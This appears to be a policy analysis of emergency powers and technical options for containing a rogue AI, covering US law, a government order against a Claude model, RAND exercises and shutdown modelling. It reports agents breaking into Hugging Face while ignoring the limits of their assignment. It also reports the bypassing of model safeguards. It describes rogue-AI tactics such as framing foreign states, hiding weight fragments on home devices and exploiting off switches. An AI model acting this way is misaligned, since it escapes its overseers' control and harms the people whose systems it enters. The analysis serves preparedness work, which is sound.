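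President Roosevelt used section 706 to take control of radio after Pearl Harbor, so Senator Rand Paul's claim that no president has ever used the power (The Western Journal's *Rand Paul Warns of Obscure 1940's Law*) is true of the internet but not of radio. A 2020 bill that did not become law would have limited the power to imminent and specific threats and required the president to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours of using it (the Office of Rep. Anna Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*).

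The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for a president to declare an emergency, but the powers this makes available come from other laws. One of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), is the basis of most American sanctions. It lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. An AI that escaped from a company in San Francisco would not obviously meet that condition, but if its copies rented servers through a foreign shell company, the Treasury might freeze the payments. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It also warns that IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include an AI model and its outputs.

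The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and facilities. It would be most useful for giving defenders computing power. Taking computing power from other customers would come closer to a shutdown, but no president has used the Act to switch off a commercial technology. President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that used the Act to make developers report on the training and safety tests of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

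| Law | Trigger | Reach | Time limit | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706 | War or threat of war for wires; any proclaimed national emergency for radio | Communications networks and stations | Six months after the war or threat ends for wires; none fixed for radio | Control of radio in the Second World War |
| National Emergencies Act | A president's declaration | None by itself | One year, renewable without limit | Emergencies after September 11 and over COVID-19 |
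| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Transactions with a foreign interest | As long as the emergency lasts | Sanctions on cloud services for Russia |
| Defense Production Act | A finding that action would promote national defence | Contracts, materials, facilities and information | Main powers lapse unless Congress renews the Act | Reporting rules for AI developers, 2023 |

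None of these laws was meant for finding and deleting programs on other people's computers. Ordinary warrants come closer. In 2021 a court let the FBI remove attackers' code from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. But investigators must describe what they are looking for, and an American warrant has no force in a foreign data centre.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

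The government's most recent use of emergency authority against an AI model relied on none of those four laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

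The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. According to S&P Global, a Commerce official, Kessler, told members of Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. No one had reported any harm from the technique.

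On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the restriction entirely on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

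The order came three days after the model's release and lasted 18 days, even though there was no visible damage. This differs greatly from the earlier cases, probably because the measure was so easy for the government. It only had to send one letter to one company, and Anthropic and its customers bore the burden. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the order hurt the people who defend networks. The order also ended quickly because Anthropic could fix the stated problem and wanted its product back. A rogue AI would have no such reason to negotiate, and its copies would keep running after the letter arrived.

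The legal basis was weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

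Officials can also get a company to limit a release without ordering it to. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models to a small group of partners first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. About two weeks later, agents running a version of it helped attack Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's tests, which the limit on customers did not affect.

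### What the government would have to prove

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

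The three proposals require different amounts of proof. Lieu's bill needs only a secretary's finding that an incident has happened. The FRONTIER Act needs a secretary's finding of imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic's draft would require a judge to agree. A judge might well have refused the Fable order, since the evidence was thin and disputed.

The same requirement could seriously delay the government's response to a rogue AI. Judges can rule within hours in an emergency, but gathering the proof would take longer. OpenAI's staff had the logs and still misread their agents' behaviour for weeks, and a government outside the company would have had even less evidence to show a court. One compromise would let officials issue a temporary order immediately but require a judge's approval to extend it beyond a few days. This would protect companies from an open-ended shutdown on weak evidence without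 making the government wait while copies of the AI spread.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the dangers. The European Commission can evaluate such a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine in Lieu's bill. But these powers mainly apply to the company that put the model on the market, so they have the same weakness against escaped copies.

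Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would reach further within the country. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of energy or communications, ministers can make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. The regulations can authorise requisitioning or destroying property, so ministers could presumably use them to order every hosting company in Britain to search its servers or disconnect them. Ministers can act when an emergency is about to occur, if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Governments have been reluctant to use these powers, and during COVID-19 the government passed a separate law instead.

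China's leaders added AI to the risks in their national emergency plan when they revised it in 2025. The plan mostly covers monitoring threats and deciding who takes charge, and it does not describe how to shut down an AI. The Cybersecurity Law provides a broader power. It lets the State Council approve temporary restrictions on network communications in particular areas during a major threat to public security. China had imposed such restrictions before it had that law, cutting off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there in July 2009. That is far longer than any American measure against an AI so far, but Xinjiang had less than 2 percent of China's population, and the rest of the country stayed online.

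## RAND's rogue-AI exercise and its study of last-resort measures

A government with the legal power to order a shutdown still has to know what to shut down and have a way to do it. RAND published work on both problems in late 2025, about eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In one project, groups that included current and former American officials played out an attack by a rogue AI. In the other, a RAND scientist asked what the United States could do on its own, at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The players in the first project wanted drastic measures from the start, but neither project found any that would reliably work.

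### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

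In the first stage, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and cut critical infrastructure off from the attackers. But they soon found they didn't know which machines those were. They had no inventory of the vulnerable systems in use, and they doubted that the government could get the owners to switch them off at short notice. Having nothing better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The less they knew about whether more attacks were coming, the more they favoured aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

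The second stage takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals because they don't communicate. Players in every run now wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought the AI had already spread too far for any response to work.

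Two of the groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

### Three suspects and three incompatible plans

The players disagreed most about attribution, meaning who or what was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government would struggle to mobilize against China while also asking for its close cooperation.

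A rogue AI would benefit from this confusion, so it would have reason to plant evidence against a foreign government. The exercise ended the confusion after a week by revealing to the players who was responsible. Attribution took nine days after the Hugging Face break-in, even though no one was trying to frame a third party.

The players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its origin, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most people with the skills to do this are employed by AI companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised, though someone would still have to decide which data centres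 to isolate.

Besides tools for attribution, the players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, and ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks officials would use to organise the response.

### What two hours can and cannot show

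An exercise like this is good at exposing gaps. When a player asks for a list of vulnerable infrastructure and nobody has one, the gap is real even if the scenario is artificial. Four groups with different backgrounds asked for many of the same things, so the results probably don't just reflect one group's ignorance.

The exercise is a much weaker guide to what a government would do. The players could recommend a shutdown without hearing from a hospital that had lost its records, and the exercise ended before support for the shutdown could fade. It also could not test the damage threshold for convening the council, because RAND's script had already convened it. In a real incident, officials might have spent days treating 26 deaths and some malfunctioning cars as a software fault.

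Later exercises in Europe came closer to testing this. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second stage, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

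The participants had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous FlowGPT was, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The attackers in the exercise were human criminals, and a rogue AI that hid its part in the damage would make it even harder to recognise when events had become a national crisis.

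### Nuclear explosions in space

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) starts where the exercise ended, with an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens catastrophe. It covers only measures that could work globally and that the United States might carry out quickly without other countries' agreement, which excludes local steps such as cutting power to a data centre.

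The most destructive of the three is detonating nuclear warheads at high altitude. The explosions would create an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and antennas. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to burn out small components attached to it.

Equipment indoors would be better protected. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50, and large data centres may be built much like this. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much equipment would fail unless a real pulse is set off.

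The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. Each detonation would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The military would have to space out the detonations because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

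The power grid is more vulnerable to the pulse than the computers are, because long wires pick up more energy. A blackout might stop the AI's data centres, but it would also deprive people of the electricity they need to survive and fight back. Shielded machines or stored backups might let the AI recover before people do. The launches would also look to Russia or China like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. Defenders who know where the AI is running can cut the power there, but otherwise they would have to black out whole continents.

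### Three ways to break the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to keep the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three methods.

The first targets routing. The internet consists of separately run networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those companies are outside the United States, and other networks' automatic safeguards might undo the change. A capable AI might also build its own routes through smaller networks.

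The second targets the domain name system, which translates names such as rand.org into numerical addresses. Thirteen root servers sit at the top of the system, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington would have a better chance of getting them all to act. However, many other servers keep copies of the root servers' records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also save the numerical addresses it needs and never look up a name. Blocking domain names worked against the earliest variants of Conficker, which relied on them for updates, but a later variant got around the block by passing code directly between machines.

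The third is physical disconnection. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the data between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. Networks also connect at over a thousand exchange points. Disconnecting everything could not be done quickly enough to help, but disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, smaller exchanges and private links would still carry some traffic.

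A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread. If its model weights take up one terabyte, a copy takes 13 minutes to arrive over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but nine days over a poor connection of 10 megabits per second. Short messages would get through almost instantly on either, so existing copies could keep coordinating. Defenders would have to use the same poor connections, and they would still have to find and delete every copy.

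### What Egypt and Iran managed

Nobody has tried to shut down the global internet, but governments have cut off whole countries. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reconstructs the Egyptian shutdown of January 2011, which President Mubarak's government ordered during mass protests. Iran's government cut off its country twice in 2026, during protests in January and again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February.

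| Shutdown | Speed | What still worked | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Most routes gone in 20 minutes | 1% of test signals got a reply, against 16–17% normally | 5.5 days | At least $18 million a day |
| Iran, January 2026 | Traffic down almost 90% in half an hour and near zero in just over two hours | About 2% of the usual visible machines | 17 days | – |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Nearly complete within about a day | About 1% of the usual visible machines | 86 to 88 days | $30–40 million a day |

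Both governments were fast because they controlled the few places where their countries connect to the world. Dainotti and colleagues count about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible blocks of internet addresses disappearing from the world's routing tables in those first 20 minutes. All of Egypt's undersea cables led to a single building owned by the state telephone company, they explain, but the United States has no such building.

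Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* is the source for the half-hour collapse in January. Iran had already been practising with local blocks. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) cites field reports of them from late December, some affecting single mobile phone masts. Officials left most of the country's routes in place and discarded the traffic at the border. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) explains that this let them restore access for chosen users while everyone else stayed offline.

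No shutdown was complete, partly by design. Dainotti and colleagues found that Egypt left its stock exchange and two national banks connected for most of the shutdown. In Iran, elites still had full access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that mobile operators' core systems and the state's own network stayed reachable, as did some Iranian companies whose traffic ran through foreign networks and bypassed the government's gateway. An AI that had broken into an exempt network could have stayed online.

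These shutdowns also cut mainly cross-border connections. During the second one, Iranians could still use a national network for banking and local messaging, according to Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*. Copies of an AI on different Iranian servers might have been able to use it too.

Egypt's internet shutdown provides some evidence that cutting connections isolates infected computers without removing the malware. Dainotti and colleagues tracked the shutdown partly through the stray traffic that infected computers send out, much of it from Conficker. This traffic dropped as the routes disappeared. *Chocolatine* (2019), a study of how to detect outages, shows that the traffic was higher than usual for several days after Egypt reconnected, while a botnet was scanning the internet.

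Iran's shutdown, the longest, shows how far a determined government can go. Sources date its start to 28 February or 1 March, which accounts for most of the difference in the table. Iran kept it up for nearly seven weeks after a ceasefire on 8 April. According to Cloudflare (2026), traffic reached only 40 percent of the year's peak even on the day access began to return. But Iran's government can arrest people who get around its restrictions, and it had far more control over public opposition than an elected government would. Repression did not guarantee success in Egypt, where the protests continued and the shutdown may have brought more people onto the streets.

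The second Iranian shutdown cost $30 to $40 million a day, or between $2.6 and $3.5 billion in total. The Egyptian figure comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the blocked services made up 3 to 4 percent of the economy. CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services* points out that the OECD's total was a minimum, because it left out business that tourism, call centres and online shops lost.

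We can use these figures to estimate roughly what an American internet shutdown would cost. A 2016 study put the loss for a highly connected country at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, according to the Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. That is about $800 million a day for 340 million Americans. Applying the OECD's percentage for Egypt to American output gives around $3 billion a day. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because neither method counts the losses if hospitals, card payments and power companies stopped working properly.

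### Sending an AI after an AI

Of Vermeer's three options, only the third aims to remove the rogue AI from the machines it occupies. A "hunter/killer" AI would spread from computer to computer, find copies of the rogue and delete them. It would have a great advantage in computing power, because governments and companies could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use what it could steal.

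The hunter would need to break into other people's computers, outwit an adaptable opponent and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that has to wait for permission may be too slow, but without that constraint it might become a second rogue AI. The July 2026 incident makes both the promise and the danger easier to believe, because OpenAI's agents broke into real companies' systems but also ignored the limits of their assignment.

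A cruder variant is "digital vermin", which Vermeer credits to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would not need to find the rogue AI, but they would slow down everyone else's work too. A built-in off switch would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. The three could also interfere with each other, since a hunter AI needs a network to travel over and an internet shutdown would remove it. Vermeer therefore suggests sending the hunter first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort.

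The study's conclusions are pessimistic partly because it considers only measures that one country could take alone, at short notice and on a global scale. Vermeer points out that if governments made arrangements in advance, they could respond together with many smaller local measures, which would do less damage and probably work better.

### Deciding in advance

Several proposals try to provide what the players lacked. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an AI that escapes human control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, better tracking of computing power, regular drills at AI companies and protection for employees who report problems. They also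 want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents, as several American states now do.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a scale that matches the response to the severity of the incident:

- **Class 0** calls for closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, up to a single data centre.
- **Class 1** justifies restrictions on important infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions, cutting networks or disabling robots.
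- **Class 2** justifies an emergency shutdown of power and industrial production. This would be a catastrophe in itself, because billions of people could lose medical care, food or water.

OpenAI's shutdown of its own models in July 2026 would count as Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents just above that level, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many. A government might therefore have to go straight from a measure that hardly anyone notices to one that affects everyone.

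Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices crash, for accidents such as AI systems triggering each other faster than people can follow. If an AI is deliberately resisting, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were sure the threat was gone. Lifting restrictions early would let the AI recover. It might, for example, hide pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them when the restrictions end. The surest remedy is to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the hardware, but it would be very hard to persuade the public to accept either after weeks with no sign of the AI.

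Gruetzemacher says that a Class 2 response on the scale requires extremely high confidence, but sets aside how officials would detect and verify an incident. That is the hardest part of the decision, and the players in both sets of exercises got stuck on it.

Finding the AI is also the weak point in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the most advanced AI development, and they graded the technology that governments would need to do so. Tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres required no new technology, but chips that report their own location and controls on ordinary computers had no working prototypes yet. Shutting down an AI that runs only in known data centres would be fairly simple, but if it had spread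 to home computers or a botnet, finding all of it might be impossible.

They also suggest identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and freelancing websites. These checks would make it harder for a lineage to earn money and rent servers, even if nobody knew it existed.

Barnett and colleagues expect that governments may not take the danger seriously until an emergency. If so, many of these tools will come too late for that emergency, since a government can't build a register of the world's AI chips in a week.

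### Willing but not able

A simple inequality shows how fear and preparation affect the decision differently. Let $L$ be the loss if the government does nothing, $p$ the probability that a rogue AI is responsible, $r$ the share of the loss that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the shutdown. The shutdown is worth ordering if

$$p\,r\,L > C$$

Suppose officials expect an attack to cause $1 trillion in losses and think the attacker is equally likely to be an AI or a hostile state. Shutting down the internet for a month would cost $90 billion, at $3 billion a day, and would prevent a tenth of the loss if the attacker is an AI. The expected benefit is $50 billion, so they should not order the shutdown. If investigators then prove that the attacker is an AI, the expected benefit doubles to $100 billion, and the shutdown is just worthwhile. A better-targeted shutdown that would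 prevent half the loss from an AI attack would be worth ordering even without that proof, because its expected benefit would be $250 billion.

Now suppose that a worse attack raises the expected loss to $10 trillion and nothing else changes. The expected benefit of the crude shutdown rises to $500 billion, so officials should order it without hesitation. But if the attacker is an AI, the country still suffers nine-tenths of the loss even with the shutdown. The players in the second stage of Robot Insurgency were in roughly this position. They were willing to do almost anything but couldn't think of a measure that was likely to help much.

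Preparation can also make governments more willing to act. Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity reduce $C$, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect it to be survivable. They might then act after less damage, while there are still few copies of the AI to find.

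## How fast mobilization came, how long it lasted and what it achieved

The players in RAND's exercise wanted drastic measures at once, but they didn't have to keep them up. The real events are a better guide to how quickly people act, how long they persist and whether their measures work. SARS and COVID-19 have separate rows because the two outbreaks ended differently.

| Event | Visible harm | Delay | Peak measures | Duration of effort | Duration of legal powers | Threat removed? |
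|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of infected machines, little damage | 12 weeks from the first version to the working group | Volunteers blocked domain names in over 100 countries | About 3 months at full strength | No emergency powers | No, only contained |
| Colonial Pipeline | Fuel shortages | 2 days to an emergency order, 20 to binding rules | Waivers, pipeline rules, seizure of the ransom | Days for fuel supply, years for police work | A week for fuel waivers, into 2023 or later for pipeline rules | DarkSide closed, ransomware continued |
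| September 11 | 2,977 deaths | 56 minutes from the first crash to the landing order, 3 days to emergency powers | Closed airspace, wars, new agencies | 2 days for the airspace, about 20 years for the wars | 25 years so far | Weakened |
| SARS | 5 reported deaths before the alert, 774 in the end | 116 days from the first case to the global alert | Isolation, contact tracing, quarantine | 115 days | Varied by country | Yes |
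| COVID-19 | 366 deaths in Italy at its lockdown, at least 20 million worldwide in the end | 23 days from WHO's first news to Hubei's lockdown, 69 to Italy's | Lockdowns, $17 trillion in support, vaccines | About 2 years in England, nearly 3 in China | About 3 years for the US emergency | No |
| Hugging Face | Stolen keys and source code | 54 days from first unauthorised internet access to the alert that stopped the tests | OpenAI shut down its own models | Days for the shutdown, weeks of delayed releases | No emergency powers | Yes, for the agents involved |

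The delays are measured from different starting points, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The speed of the response had little to do with how severe the threat turned out to be. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as the September 11 hijackers did, yet most governments took weeks to impose broad restrictions, while the FAA grounded flights in a morning. Responses were fastest where the harm was sudden and obvious and one organisation already controlled the planes, trucks or servers involved.

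In the slow cases, much of the delay came before anyone in charge understood the problem. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI later admitted early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The largest efforts did not remove the most threats either. Health workers eliminated SARS with thermometers and isolation wards, but COVID-19 persisted despite a $17 trillion response. Removing a threat seems to require knowing where it is and being able to act there. Doctors could recognise and isolate nearly every infectious SARS patient, and OpenAI owned the machines its agents ran on. The volunteers who fought Conficker could see which addresses were infected but had no right to clean the computers.

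### The disasters that nobody mobilized against

Six episodes this different can suggest explanations but can't prove them. They are also well known partly because people responded to them, so they overstate how often serious harm leads to mobilization. The ransomware attack that hit 250 American healthcare facilities during the pandemic drew a far smaller response than the Colonial Pipeline attack. If there were forty incidents as harmful as the ones in the table and governments mobilized against only five, the mobilization rate would be one in eight.

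A list of famous cases is also biased in the other direction. It leaves out many of the best early responses, because a threat that somebody stops on its first day rarely becomes famous. Conficker and Hugging Face are useful partly because governments did so little about them, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### How attention fades

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. A problem that only specialists worry about suddenly alarms the public, which is at first enthusiastic about solving it. People then realise how much they would have to give up to solve it, and interest declines while the problem is still largely unresolved. After that, the problem gets occasional attention. As Simonpoli (2023) explains, Downs thought the cycle applied only to problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit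 many other people, and do not stay exciting. A lineage that steals computing power fits this description well, but one that blacks out a city does not, at least until power is restored.

Downs relied on his own impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it, but in housing, which peaked in the 1940s, it was about the same. Reorganising an agency is not the same as working hard on a problem, but the result fits the years after September 11, when public concern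 faded and the new agencies stayed.

Two studies used Wikipedia traffic to measure the decline in attention day by day. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) found that views of articles about an event fell exponentially for 10 or 11 days after their peak and then much more slowly, with a small revival around the first anniversary. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that the death toll of an aircraft crash did not correlate significantly with how fast attention decayed, but that after high-impact crashes, initial attention predicted long-term interest well. A worse disaster might therefore attract more attention at every stage without holding it for longer. Governments can keep people working on a problem after readers lose interest, so I trust these studies more on the pattern of decline than on how long a mobilization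 would last.

New attacks can restart the cycle. *Changing Homeland Security*, written after the 2005 London bombings, argued that American interest in homeland security had almost reached Downs's final stage before the bombings renewed the alarm. It predicted another quick decline unless more attacks followed. Gallup later found that each spike in concern about terrorism since 2001 had been smaller than the one before. This could mean that people get used to a threat, but the later scares also involved much less harm to Americans. A rogue AI that attacked again on the same scale might well revive the whole effort.

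### Emergency powers last longer than emergencies

American presidents declared 62 national emergencies between 1978, when the National Emergencies Act took effect, and September 2019, when 34 were still in force. The Brennan Center, which compiled the figures, found that the emergencies that had ended lasted 9.6 years on average. The average for all 62 will probably be higher, because this figure leaves out the 34 that had not ended.

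However, all but five of the emergencies used IEEPA, the law behind most American sanctions, so the average largely reflects how long the United States stays on bad terms with particular governments and groups. It is weak evidence about disasters, including how long a president could keep data centres switched off after one.

Some declared emergencies last with hardly any attention. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (June 2026) lists one from April 1980 that no president appears to have renewed or ended. Another technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. Presidents also find new uses for old emergencies. In 2017, President Trump used the one declared after September 11 to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, quoted in Truthout, argues that such powers are meant to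 last only until Congress has time to act.

Other countries set shorter deadlines. According to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*, Albania's government can declare a state of natural disaster for up to 30 days but needs parliament's consent to extend it. Armenia declared a 30-day emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020 and prolonged it until July. A short deadline makes a government defend its measures while people still remember why it introduced them. But the length of the deadline doesn't determine how many people work on the problem, so a president could hold emergency powers because of a rogue AI for twenty years while only a dozen investigators looked for it.

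### A model of delay and fatigue

Suppose that a government mobilizes late and then gradually loses interest. The following model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for a rogue AI. A lineage starts with $N_0$ copies and grows at rate $g$ a day. After a delay of $D$ days it has $N_0e^{gD}$ copies, and defenders begin to remove them. They start at a rate of $m$ a day, but their effort fades with a time constant $T$, so that after $s$ days of mobilization the removal rate is $me^{-s/T}$. (After $T$ days, it has fallen to about 37 percent of its starting value.) The population then changes according to

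$$\frac{dN}{ds} = \left(g - me^{-s/T}\right)N$$

Dividing by $N$ and adding up the changes from the start of mobilization gives

$$\ln N(s) = \ln N_0 + gD + gs - mT\left(1 - e^{-s/T}\right)$$

If $m$ is greater than $g$, the population shrinks until the fading removal rate has dropped to the growth rate. That happens when $me^{-s/T} = g$, or $s = T\ln(m/g)$. Putting this value of $s$ into the equation gives the lowest point:

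$$\ln N_{\min} = \ln N_0 + gD - T\left[m - g - g\ln(m/g)\right]$$

Suppose there are 100 copies at first, they double every 30 days ($g$ is about 0.023), and defenders initially remove them at a rate of 0.10 a day. The table also shows the chance that the lineage never dies out if each copy multiplies or disappears at random at these rates, independently of the others.

| Scenario | Copies when mobilization starts | Lowest expected number | Chance that the lineage survives |
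|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ = 60 days, $T$ = 180 days | 400 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Delay doubled to 120 days | 1,600 | 0.7 | 12% |
| $T$ halved to 90 days | 400 | 8 | 89% |
| Removal rate $m$ halved to 0.05 | 400 | 78 | Over 99% |

With an expected 0.2 copies left, the lineage is probably extinct. If $T$ is halved, about eight copies remain after 132 days, and their number grows again as the search winds down. Halving the removal rate is even worse.

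The example may understate how much delay matters. Each day of delay adds $g$ to $\ln N_{\min}$, and each extra day of $T$ subtracts the expression in square brackets, which is 0.043 here, so one extra day of $T$ offsets nearly two days of delay. But for a lineage that doubles every ten days, it takes 13 extra days of $T$ to offset one day of delay. With the original values of $D$, $T$ and $m$, that lineage would grow to 6,400 copies before the mobilization and never fall below about 2,500. A day of delay and a day of $T$ have equal effects when $m$ is about 3.15 times $g$, which with a removal rate of 0.10 means a doubling time of about 22 days. If copies doubled every three days, as early COVID-19 cases did, defenders would need a removal rate above 0.23 just to make the population shrink.

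Gallup's figures on terrorism as the country's top problem imply a $T$ of about 380 days for the year after September 11. The volunteers who fought Conficker worked at full strength for only about three months, which suggests a shorter value. But public concern and volunteer hours are rough substitutes for a removal rate, which also depends on how good the tools are.

### What the model leaves out

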